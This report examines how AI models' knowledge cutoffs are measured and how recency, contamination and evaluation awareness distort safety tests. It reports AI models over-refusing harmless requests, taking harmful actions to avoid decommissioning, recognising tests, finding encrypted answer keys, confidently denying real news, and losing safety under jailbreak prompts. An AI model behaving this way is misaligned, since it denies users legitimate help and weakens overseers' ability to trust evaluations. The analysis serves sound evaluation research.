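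When a model is allowed to abstain, a multiple-choice test of recent facts can miss almost everything it knows. In the "IDK" experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's forced-choice score, corrected for guessing, implies that it knew about 38% of the answers. When it could abstain, it gave fewer than a tenth of those answers. Scores that low leave almost no room for a visible decline, so allowing abstention can create a floor effect even in a model that knows a lot.

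Even a forced-choice score may understate what a model has stored. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared the answers that three models favoured in their outputs with rankings computed from their internal states. The internal rankings were more accurate, by a relative average of 40%. This doesn't show whether measuring with internal rankings would change the date at which a model's score declines.

### Choosing a format

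The right format depends on what the evaluator needs to know.

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Up to what date does the model know new facts? | Forced choice, with a correction for guessing and an older model as a control |
| Could the model already know the outcome of a past event? | The same test, with the release date as the safer limit |
| How current are the answers that users receive? | Open questions with abstention allowed and the product's own system prompt |
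| How far can users rely on "I know" and "I don't know"? | Both formats on the same facts, with separate accuracy for claimed and denied facts |
| What cutoff will the model state? | A direct question in several wordings |

Forced choice is the better basis for a knowledge horizon because the horizon is meant to describe what the model knows. The format matters less for a model such as Grok-4, which rarely abstained on news from before its cutoff. If a cautious model is allowed to abstain, evaluators should report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for each month. If abstentions rise while the attempted answers stay accurate, they should repeat the questions as a forced choice before treating the drop in correct answers as the end of the model's knowledge.

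## Whether different measurements give the same date

Two careful tests can give different knowledge horizons for the same model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a test of market memory gives October 2024, while Li and colleagues' financial questions give February 2025. The difference could come from the model, the questions or chance.

### Recall inside a decision task

The October date comes from *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026), which tests whether models use hindsight when they make decisions about the past. Each model receives a summary of the US economy for one of the 258 months from January 2005 to June 2026, based only on figures available at the time. It then writes eight trading ideas, each predicting which way the market will move. A model that recalls what happened next could predict well without any skill at forecasting.

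Two further tasks measure memory directly. In the first, the model sees a month's figures without the date and has to name the month. GPT-5.5 gave the right year for every month up to the end of 2024, so removing the date did not stop it from identifying the period. Haiku 4.5 gave the right year for only 20% of those months.

In the second, the model sees only a date and has to recall which way the market then moved. Jia repeats the question 20 times for each month and calculates a recall rate. The horizon is the last month with a rate above 10%.

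The recall rate seems to count every direction a model gives, right or wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had a recall rate of 95% for the months up to the end of 2024, but it was right about only half of them. Jia therefore reports a horizon only for the 12 of 15 models that were right more often than chance. Haiku 4.5 was right 69% of the time. This is modest evidence of memory, because a model that always answered "up" would also beat 50% if the market rose in most months.

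The 12 horizons range from December 2023 for Llama 3.1 70B to October 2025 for Claude Sonnet 5. Developers had published cutoffs for seven of these models. Jia's date was three to eight months earlier than the developer's for five of them, the same for Llama 3.1 70B, and one month later for GPT-5.4-mini.

Some of the choices behind these dates have little effect on them. Moving the threshold anywhere between 5% and 20% changed the date by at most a month for 9 of the 12 models, though by up to nine months for Kimi-K2.6. Jia also ran Qwen3.6-27B at three levels of numerical precision, and its dates stayed within a month of each other. Temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, mattered more. When Jia lowered it for three models, one model's date moved by four months, as much as the gap between Haiku 4.5's two dates.

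Using one date for every model can also distort a result. When Jia removed the dates from figures for February 2025 to June 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right year for 11 of the 16 months with a usable answer. That score overstates how well the model reasons about unfamiliar data, because nine of the 17 months were within its measured horizon. On the later months, it was right for three of eight.

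A fact within a model's horizon may still have no effect on its decisions. Jia measured how much more often models predicted a fall in crisis months than in calm ones. Adding the date to otherwise undated figures widened this difference by 38 percentage points for Haiku 4.5 but had no detectable effect for Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama's recall extended to its declared cutoff.

### A quiz about daily events

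An informal analysis on a personal blog in August 2026 used questions that ask what happened on a particular day and give eight possible answers, so a blind guess is right 12.5% of the time instead of 25%. The analysis took its facts from Wikipedia pages such as "2025 in the United States" and judged the date by eye from where the error rate rises on a graph.

On this quiz, the knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family ends around late February 2026, and that of the Claude models from Opus 4.7 onward ends in late December 2025. The blogger infers that these Claude models come from one training run, but this is speculative because separate runs could use text that ends at the same time. The knowledge of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna appeared to extend into the future, probably because its error rate was high throughout, with no clear rise to mark where its knowledge ends.

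### Models with more than one date

The table covers models that have dates from more than one source. The developer's date for DeepSeek-V4-Flash comes from *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test in which models try to rediscover the ideas of published papers by asking yes-or-no questions. The dates from *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* mark the middle of a decline. Any range given for Li and colleagues runs from the Transition Start to the FinCut Boundary.

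| Model | Declared cutoff | Measured dates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 for reliable knowledge, July 2025 for training data | Jia: October 2024; Li and colleagues: January to February 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | Informal quiz: late February 2026 for the family; Li and colleagues: November 2025 to June 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About May 2025, for some of the data | Jia: July 2025 |
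| GPT-5 | 30 September 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues: June and October 2024; *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*: July–September 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues: October 2023; Jia: December 2023 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues: autumn 2023; *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*: January–March 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues: February and September 2023; *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*: April–June 2021 |

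A name in the table may refer to different versions of a model. Li and colleagues report testing the version of Haiku 4.5 dated 1 October 2025, whereas Jia gives only the model's name. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which Li and colleagues also tested, is a later model than V4-Flash, so its Boundary of June 2026 does not belong in the comparison.

The dates for GPT-5 agree well, but those for Llama 3.3 70B are about two years apart. The dates for Haiku 4.5 also differ, though the gap may be sampling error. When Li and colleagues resampled their questions, the middle 90% of the model's Boundaries ran from July 2024 to April 2025, which includes Jia's date of October 2024.

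### Start or end of the decline

Some gaps between dates disappear when the dates are placed on the same coverage curve, and GPT-5.6 Sol is the best example. Its fitted accuracy starts to fall in November 2025 and reaches its lower level in June 2026, so it is halfway down between February and March. The declared cutoff of 16 February and the quiz's estimate of late February are both close to that midpoint. All these dates could therefore be points on a single decline of about seven months.

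GPT-5 fits the same pattern. Pęzik and colleagues found drops in June and October 2024, on either side of the July–September midpoint from the financial facts. For Llama 3.1 70B, average news scores changed in October 2023, which is compatible with market recall that lasted until December.

This explanation fails for Haiku 4.5. Jia's low threshold should give a date near the end of a decline, but the date it gives, October 2024, is three months before the start of the decline that Li and colleagues measured. If the gap between the two tests is real, it must have another cause.

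### Subject matter

The gap for Llama 3.3 70B is too large to come from the choice between start and end. The model still averaged 1.54 out of 2 on news from January 2023, but its accuracy on US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions had fallen past its midpoint by mid-2021. The answer format doesn't explain the gap either. The financial test forced the model to choose an answer, which should reveal more knowledge than the news test, where it could abstain.

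The difference most likely comes from subject matter, since a model may learn a period's major news stories without learning its month-end share prices. GPT-4o's financial date is also earlier than its news date. GPT-5's two dates are about the same, perhaps because it retained more obscure figures.

The available results for Haiku 4.5 are not enough to test this explanation. Jia asked about the direction of the market, while Li and colleagues asked about many kinds of financial fact in two countries. Separate dates for each subject or country would help, but Li and colleagues could not obtain any for this model. They found no significant decline in the Chinese or the American questions alone, and the only subject with a decline, the economy and policy, had no reliable date.

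A date measured on one subject risks being treated as a general fact about the model. Gao and colleagues needed research papers that their models had not seen. The developer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had not reported a cutoff, so Gao and colleagues list December 2024, which Jia estimated from what the model remembered about the market. That date may not hold for machine-learning research, but they chose papers that first appeared after 31 August 2025, which leaves a margin of eight months.

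### Answer format

GPT-6 Astra abstained almost every time in the "IDK" experiment, which Li and colleagues also ran on four other models. The questions covered January to September 2026.

| Model | Questions attempted with "IDK" allowed | Accuracy on attempted questions | Accuracy on all questions with "IDK" allowed | Accuracy when forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 36.3% | 52.2% | 18.9% | 38.0% |
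| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17.1% | 57.0% | 9.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.4% | 69.9% | 10.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 75.6% | 9.5% | 41.7% |

Sol scored higher than Terra when forced to answer, but only half as high as Terra when it could abstain. Terra was mainly more willing to guess, so a reader who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that it had more recent knowledge.

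These figures cover nine months together and give no separate dates, so they don't show how far abstention moves a horizon. But they make Jia's early date for Haiku 4.5 easier to understand. If a model stops offering answers while it can still choose the right one from a list, a test based on how often it offers an answer will give an earlier date. This could also explain why Jia's dates were early for five of the seven models with published cutoffs.

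The effect can also go the other way. On the financial facts in the previous section, Llama 3.3 70B kept claiming to know answers for seven quarters after its accuracy fell. A test based on those claims would give a later date than one based on its accuracy.

Jia's dates for the end of the two Gemini 2.5 models' recall are seven and eight months earlier than Google's declared cutoff, and answer formatting does not explain the gap. The software read these two models' answers more strictly than the other models' and rejected 25.7% of one model's replies as badly formatted, which could have made recall appear to end too early. Both dates stayed the same when Jia read the replies again under the more lenient rule.

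To measure the effect of format properly, researchers would have to ask the same model about the same facts in both formats, using facts from enough months to fit a curve for each format.

### Newer text in later training

A model can also know facts from after its declared cutoff because later training added newer text. GPT-6 Astra provides the strongest evidence for this. Its Boundary of June 2026 is two months after its declared cutoff and hardly varies between resamples. Its Boundary for individual assets is also June, so it still answered some questions about May's share returns correctly, and older knowledge is little help with such questions. Newer text is a likely source, since OpenAI's disclosures do not rule out training data from after the cutoff.

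The evidence for Sol is weaker because its Boundary is less certain. The model's knowledge could have ended in March, only a few weeks after the declared cutoff. Answers that it could infer from older data may account for the rest.

A model trained on newer data does not necessarily know about more recent events. In the informal quiz, Claude Opus 5 seemed to know nothing more recent than earlier Claude models did, although its declared cutoff is May 2026 and theirs is January 2026. Questions about the versions of software packages gave the same result. Anthropic may have included text from the months between these cutoffs without the model learning many of the facts in it, but a single informal test cannot establish this.

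A measured date later than the declared one therefore doesn't make the declaration false. There are several ways in which both can be right:

- The developer may declare the last month for which the model is reliable, while the test marks the month in which the last traces of knowledge disappear. A model could score 80% in February, 60% in March and 40% in April, then fall to guessing in May. A declared cutoff of February and a measured end of May would both be accurate.
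- The declaration may cover only part of the data. According to Gao and colleagues, DeepSeek's summary says that some of the data for V4-Flash dates from no later than about May 2025. The rest could be newer, which would explain Jia's date of July.
- Good guesses about slow-moving statistics may make the measured date too late.

A measured date earlier than the declared one doesn't mean the declaration is false, since a model may have been trained on text about an event without learning enough to answer a question about it.

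### Models trained up to a known date

The surest way to check a test is to use it on a model whose training data ends at a known date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe such a model in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on about 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from books in Harvard's libraries.

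The researchers also tried to keep modern knowledge out of post-training. Example answers are usually written by people or modern models, and using those would have introduced modern knowledge, so the researchers built answers from passages published before 1914. Software rejected any answer that used words absent from its passage, apart from common function words.

To test the cutoff, they collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. They first measured how surprising each model found a description of the event together with its year. The measure is bits per byte:

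bits per byte = −ln p(description and year) ÷ (ln 2 × length in bytes)

Here, p is the probability the model gives to the whole passage. A higher value of the measure means more surprise. Unlike perplexity per token, the measure does not depend on how a model divides text into tokens, so different models are easier to compare.

TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for those after it. Surprisal also rose for events around and after the cutoffs of two other historical models, Talkie-1930 and GPT-1900. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed no such rise across the twentieth century. These results are good evidence that the measure responds to the end of the training data.

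A description of a space launch would surprise a 1913 model even if the description gave no date. Surprise scores are less useful for finding an exact date, because the researchers averaged them by decade and part of the rise may come from unfamiliar language rather than unfamiliar events. In a separate test of everyday common sense, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40% when the researchers rewrote the questions in the style of the 1800s, while a modern Qwen model's fell from 66% to 54%.

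The second measure was recall. The researchers described an event and asked the model to explain it and give the year. They left out descriptions that contained a year and kept the 1,744 events that a modern Gemini model could explain and date correctly. Gemini also graded the answers. The strict standard required the right year and at least one correct detail that was not in the question, while the relaxed standard required only the detail.

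### Why silence about later events can mislead

Under the strict standard, TypewriterLM recalled 6.2% of events from before its cutoff and 0.1% of events from after it. The 0.1% is informative only because the 6.2% is well above zero. The table shows how many later events each model would have recalled if it had known them as well as the earlier ones. These comparisons are rough because the later events may be easier or harder than the earlier ones.

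| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events tested | Expected if known equally well | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 34.5% | 1,025 | About 354 | 0 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 1,168 | About 72 | 1 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 1,246 | About 70 | 0 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% | 1,252 | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0% | 1,350 | 0 | 0 |

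TypewriterLM's one correct answer instead of about 72 is strong evidence that it lacks general knowledge of the years after 1913. TimeCapsuleLLM's result provides no evidence about its cutoff, because the model recalled no earlier events either and would probably have scored zero even if its training data had included the whole twentieth century.

A few facts from after 1913 passed the filter on TypewriterLM's training data. When asked when the Republic of Czecho-Slovakia was founded, the model gave 27 November 1918 as the date it was proclaimed. Luo and colleagues found a possible source in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a serial that began in 1882. The library data can list a serial's first year as the date of its later volumes, so volumes from after 1913 were included. An earlier version of TypewriterLM described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the *Journal of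 the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789, had the same dating problem. TypewriterLM also correctly gave 1919 as the year the International Labour Organization was founded, and the researchers have not found the source.

These cases show that a cutoff "by construction" is only as accurate as the dates on the documents. Using the last event it could describe would have put the horizon of the earlier version of TypewriterLM at 1964, half a century after almost all of its training data.

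### What historical models can validate

Researchers can use historical models to confirm that surprise rises and recall falls after the training data ends, and to identify tests that detect knowledge a model should not have, but not to check whether a test of a modern model is accurate to the month. TypewriterLM's text is mostly from the nineteenth century, and its events are dated only by year. Its data also lacks the web's mix of new pages and old copies, and its post-training did not teach it to state a modern cutoff or refuse questions about later events.

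Smaller models trained on recent text should be a closer match, but the eleven that researchers tested on dated financial facts scored too close to guessing to show a decline. A convincing check would need a model that recalls many recent facts and whose training data ends in a known month. Researchers could then give it the news, financial and market tests and see which gave the right date.

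## Safety tests that depend on recent facts

Dates can affect a safety test in three ways. The right answer may have changed since the model's knowledge ended, a harmful answer may need a fact the model doesn't have, or the model may have been trained on the test. Other test items have the same right answer in any year.

| Type of item | Role of the date | Possible effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
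| Changed answer | The right answer changed after the model's horizon | The model gives outdated or false information without any harmful intent behind the request |
| Missing fact | A harmful answer needs a fact from after the horizon | The model passes because it cannot help |
| Published test | The test became public before the horizon | The model passes because it remembers the test |
| Timeless | The right answer never changes | None, provided the wording is new |

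### When the right answer has changed

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country, as The Boston Globe reported in *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026). Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern Time that day, the magazine *Wired* asked the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as the AI search service Perplexity, why this had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the conditions of the test.

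When asked about Maduro's capture, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity replied that Maduro was still president as of late 2025 and that claims of his capture probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's product did not make this mistake.

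The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so it could not have learned about the raid in training. But CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, argues that the cutoff was not the real cause. The Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later and got a correct answer based on a web search. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the first answer was probably wrong because ChatGPT did not search the web.

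The cutoff and the missing search both contributed, but neither explains why the answers were so confident. A model that lacks a fact can still answer safely by saying its information may be out of date. Evaluators should therefore record confident denials separately from admissions of ignorance.

A test's answer key can go out of date too. In December 2025, a model could reasonably have refused to write a news report announcing Maduro's capture, but by 4 January 2026 the same report would have been true. A model that still refused would pass under the old key and fail under a corrected one.

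The blood-lead question in LLMLagBench shows that a right answer can change in stages. Pęzik and colleagues date the question's limit of 15 micrograms per decilitre to February 2024, but under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/869* (2024), that limit takes effect much later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | An EU advisory committee gives its opinion on the draft law |
| October 2023 | Llama 3.1's knowledge probably ends |
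| 26 February 2024 | The Council of the EU adopts its decision |
| 13 March 2024 | The European Parliament and the Council sign the directive |
| 9 April 2026 | Deadline for national laws, with a limit of 30 micrograms per decilitre |
| 1 January 2029 | The limit falls to 15 micrograms |

The previous limit was 70 micrograms, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Limits down for on-the-job lead exposure* (2026), so the 15-microgram limit was not yet binding when the researchers tested the model. Their concern about its answer still has some basis, because the directive also requires medical surveillance for workers with more than 9 micrograms. A worker at 15 micrograms would therefore need monitoring without exceeding the new limit.

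The American thresholds in Llama's answer raise a separate problem, because a model could state American law correctly and still give poor medical advice. J. J. Keller's *Toxic and Hazardous Substances* reproduces a letter in which OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, acknowledged that the blood-lead levels for removing workers from exposure no longer matched medical guidelines. The levels were 50 micrograms in construction and 60 in general industry.

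The horizon explains only part of Llama's error. The final directive could not have been in the training data, but the draft was under discussion seven months before the model's likely cutoff. The question would have been a better test if it had named a country and a date, because graders could then have checked the answer against the rules in force there on that date.

### When a harmful answer needs a newer fact

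Some harmful tasks require recent information. For example, exploiting a newly disclosed software flaw may require details published after the model's horizon. A model without those details may give a useless answer, and a grader who considers only the potential for harm will mark it as safe. That rating may be correct for that answer, but it doesn't show that the model would have refused if it had known more.

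A model that passes a safety test because it lacks a recent fact may fail once a user pastes that fact into the conversation. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) measured how supplied information affects models' answers to harmless questions about world events. For events after their cutoffs, six models answered 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions correctly from memory, and 71.6% to 86.9% when given a short passage that contained the answer. The study did not test whether models would use supplied facts to cause harm, but it suggests that a missing fact alone is a weak safeguard.

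An explicit refusal is better evidence of good behaviour than a failed attempt, so graders should record the two separately. When a model tries and fails, a matched control task can help show why. This is a harmless task that needs the same skill and, in this case, should need equally recent facts.

Missing facts can also make a model less safe. If investigators expose a charity as a fraud after the model's horizon, the model may help promote it because nothing in the request looks harmful.

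### When the model may remember the test

A published test can enter a model's training data just as news does. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans? (2026)* describes several ways this can happen. Developers may collect the test files from the web, or collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Similar questions and answers may appear in post-training data, and some developers may deliberately include test items to raise their models' scores.

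Restricting access to a test does not fully keep it out of training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that people quickly copy new tests to other sites. Restricted tests may also leak indirectly, for instance when a developer trains one model on another model's output.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes between a model that has trained on a benchmark's practice examples and one that has seen the test items or near copies of them. Either kind of exposure can inflate the score on a reasoning test. Practice on similar requests is less of a problem for a safety test, because developers want models to learn to refuse harmful requests. The safety test needs to measure whether the model also refuses requests that differ from its training examples.

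The most direct recent evidence comes from contamination research that is not specific to safety. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes audits in which an AI agent stated hidden test requirements it had not been given in 23% of its attempts. Its predecessor never did. The newer agent also kept following the requirements after a change to the task contradicted them, which is hard to explain unless it had memorized them.

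The same paper tested four public base models (pretrained but not post-trained) on 20 benchmarks. Given a few items from a test, some of the models wrote out other complete items, including the options and answers.

There is less evidence about safety tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examined ten guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content. It reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts that did not come from public benchmarks, and suggests contamination as a possible reason. The new prompts may also have been harder, so the drop does not prove that the models had memorised the public ones.

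Evaluators could check whether a model remembers a published test item by editing the item so that the request becomes harmless. If the model still refuses, it may be reacting to familiar wording, or it may be overcautious. Comparing its refusals of edited items with its refusals of equally harmless requests in new wording would help to separate these explanations. *SDEval* (2025) takes a broader approach to contamination by changing the items in safety tests for models that handle both images and text.

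Dates can show whether a model could have seen a test during training. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports results on AgentHarm, a test of harmful multi-step tasks, and AgentDojo, which tests whether malicious instructions can divert a model from its assigned task. The card cites a 2024 publication for AgentDojo, and Grok-4's knowledge of the news extends to about November 2024, so its training data could have included the test. The AgentHarm publication is from 2025, but researchers often post tests online before formal publication. These dates don't show that Grok-4 memorised either test or that memory affected its scores.

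A test published after a model's horizon is safer but, as with forecasting tests, the release date is a firmer boundary.

### Recognising a test without having seen it

An implausible scenario or an obvious trap can let a model recognise a safety test that was never in its training data. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model may also remember a test item without showing any sign that it recognises a test. A knowledge horizon helps establish whether the model could have seen a test item in training, but it reveals little about evaluation awareness.

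*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes work by the UK's AI Security Institute that measures how often models mention a test unprompted. If a model suspects it is being tested and acts on that suspicion, its behaviour may not indicate how it would behave in real use. According to the study, some suspicion may be unavoidable, since many of the risks under test arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably do not yet give to models.

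It is difficult to tell whether Claude Haiku 4.5 remembers a test scenario or recognises it as a test. Anthropic had tested earlier models on scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 showed many clear signs of evaluation awareness in all three, according to a passage of its system card that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Anthropic withheld the full results because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

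Anthropic released the methods behind its earlier tests in June 2025 with *Agentic misalignment*. Haiku 4.5's training data extends to July 2025, so it could include them, but the model's reliable knowledge ends in February. If the model recognises the tests, the contrived scenarios are therefore a more likely explanation than detailed memory, although the available evidence cannot rule out memory. UK AISI's *Agentic Misalignment*, an open version of the test, can score evaluation awareness separately from harmful behaviour.

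Recognising a test does not affect every model in the same way. In one of Anthropic's original experiments, a model misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real. *Propensities Please* (2026) put 13 open-weight models in simple scenarios where a harmful action could protect them from a threat such as decommissioning. The models' written reasoning showed that they recognised the tests, but none appeared to behave well because of it. They mostly either refused, citing honesty, or took the harmful action anyway.

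A model can be aware that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model did not always put into words. In a report on alignment audits, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model never mentioned a test, but acknowledges that this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

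### Whether search solves the problem

Search can correct an outdated answer only if the model looks for newer information, finds a reliable source and uses it properly. The Maduro case shows how a model can fail to look. The blood-lead question is even harder because nothing in it suggests that the rules have changed.

A chatbot can give an outdated answer even when search is available. In Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, an informal test from September 2026, Claude named the iPhone 17 series as Apple's newest phones, although search was on and Apple had already announced the iPhone 18 Pro. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all correctly named the winner of that summer's World Cup. The article does not report whether each product ran a search, so the reason for Claude's error is unclear.

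A successful search can also return false material. After Maduro's capture, EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reported that many images of the event were forgeries, though the capture was real.

FutureBench tests how models handle passages that conflict with what they know. Lai and Huang took 3,629 English questions from the world-events test by Almeida and colleagues. Of these, 1,827 concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the declared cutoffs of the five models that answered them. The other 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of those five models and a sixth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

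Each model first answered without a passage, to show which questions it could already answer correctly. It then answered with a passage that supported the right answer, a planted false answer or neither. The standard prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if the two conflicted.

| Model | Correct on later events, no passage | Correct on later events, true passage | False answers adopted, earlier events | False answers adopted, later events |
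|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.3% | 82.7% | 79.9% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.8% | 82.0% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.8% | 86.6% | 82.1% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.6% | 86.9% | 42.7% | 92.0% |
| o4-mini | 10.0% | 86.2% | 33.9% | 80.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% | 71.6% | Not tested | 71.6% |

All five models that answered both sets adopted more false answers about later events than about earlier ones. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but results from the earlier events alone also suggest that models are less likely to adopt a false answer when they know the right one. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer to 33% of the questions it had answered correctly without a passage, compared with 76% of the others. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 63% and 92%, so it often adopted the false answer even when it knew the right one.

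An event's date did not fully determine whether a model could answer questions about it from memory. Without a passage, GPT-5.1 correctly answered about 78% of the questions about earlier events, while DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered 41%. Some questions in the later set concern older facts. For example, a question for an event from April 2026 is about which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022. Such questions help explain how models got any of the later answers right from memory.

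A second prompt often led to worse results. It told models to check whether the passage was trustworthy but also to use it as the main basis for their answer. On earlier events, false answers became more common for all five models, rising from 34% to 87% for o4-mini. Much of the increase came from questions the models had answered correctly under the standard prompt.

Three models adopted fewer false answers about later events with this prompt, mainly because they abstained more. They also rejected more true passages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy with a true passage fell from 72% to 56%.

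A third prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to trust its own knowledge first. On earlier events, this prompt restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced, depending on the model. It helped less when the model had little knowledge of the events. On events from December 2025 to April 2026, o4-mini still adopted 75% of the false answers, down from 82% with the standard prompt.

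These figures do not show how often search misleads models in practice. The researchers planted every false answer, and the models saw a single passage with no source instead of a page of search results. One language model wrote the passages and judged the answers. A second model agreed with its judgements on 92% of a sample of 200, but no person checked them.

For the other types of item, search can supply the missing fact that a harmful answer needs, so a closed-book test may make a product with search look safer than it is. Search can also lead a model to a published test while the model is taking it, whatever the model's knowledge horizon. *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, a third-party summary by Samsen Knowledge, reports that this happened in a small number of cases.

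A closed-book horizon still indicates when a model depends on search. For facts from after the horizon, a correct answer has to come from the search results, the user or a good guess. If no search runs, the model falls back on older knowledge, as ChatGPT did on 3 January. If the search returns a false account, the model has little knowledge to compare it with. Evaluators can use the horizon to choose questions that test for these failures, ask each question with search on and off, and record whether a search took place.

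### Items that do not depend on the date

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes "refusal benchmarks", which consist of harmful questions that a model can answer safely only by refusing. A model needs no recent facts to judge a request for a message that would frighten a former partner into silence, and a web search would not make the request acceptable.

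The publication date of such a test can still matter, because a model may have memorised its wording. If evaluators write a new request of the same kind and the model refuses it, the result does not depend on the model's knowledge horizon.

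## Reading a safety pass rate with capability scores and the horizon

A safety pass rate is evidence of restraint only for items on which the model had the skill and the facts to cause harm. Restraint here means that the model could have caused the harm and did not. The argument has four premises:

1. A pass records that graders found no unsafe result on an item.
2. Restraint can lead to a pass, but so can a lack of skill, a misunderstanding or a missing fact.
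3. A capability suite helps to rule out a lack of skill only if it tests the skill that the item needs.
4. A knowledge horizon helps to rule out a missing fact only if the fact is recent.

Suppose evaluators ask a model to break into a test server through a software flaw announced last month, and the server is still secure at the end. The model may have declined, used the wrong commands, attacked the wrong machine or lacked information about the flaw. If graders check only the server, all four outcomes count as passes. A high score for building websites would not show that the model could attack a server, and even a high score for attacking servers would not show that it had information about this flaw.

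### Whether a refusal is enough

Some tests measure refusals rather than the absence of harm. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* describes one in which software judges whether a model's replies to 400 harmful requests are safe. AIMS has results for 81 models and lists the test as saturated, so the test probably no longer distinguishes the safest models from one another.

A model can pass a test like this by refusing almost everything. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) measured how often models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a shop owner's question about common shoplifting methods. They used a language model to write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones, then kept the rewritten requests that a majority of three other models judged safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 harmless prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones, and a separate set of 600 harmful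 prompts.

Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89, so most of the models that looked safest were also the most likely to refuse legitimate requests. Llama 2 70B refused 96.0% of the hard harmless prompts. OpenAI reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate on these prompts from 57.4% to 12.7% over three releases, but the last release refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. Users would normally see lower refusal rates on harmless prompts, because the hard set contains only prompts that several leading models had refused.

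Stanford AIMS's *OR-Bench* combines the two kinds of prompt in one score, using 150 of each. Llama 2 70B scores 50%, the same as a model that refuses every prompt would.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer tests show the same problem. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) covers situations in which an agent, a model that takes actions with software tools, must either proceed or hold back. The agents wrongly proceeded in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back, which would look excellent on its own, but they wrongly held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded.

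The refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology questions, models refused 30.2% of prompts by a strict definition and 47.3% when partial answers and missing responses were also counted. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests.

Even an apparent refusal can result from a lack of skill. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reports that agents can seem safer on complex tasks because they fail to plan the steps, and the test counts this failure as a refusal.

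A safety pass rate describes a model's behaviour under one kind of prompting, and a model that refuses a plain request may comply with a disguised one. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 a safety score of 91.59% on standard text benchmarks but 54.26% when the prompts used known methods of getting around safeguards. The ranking of the five language models also changed, with Grok 4.1 Fast moving from last on the standard benchmarks (66.60%) to second under attack (46.39%).

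### When inability protects people

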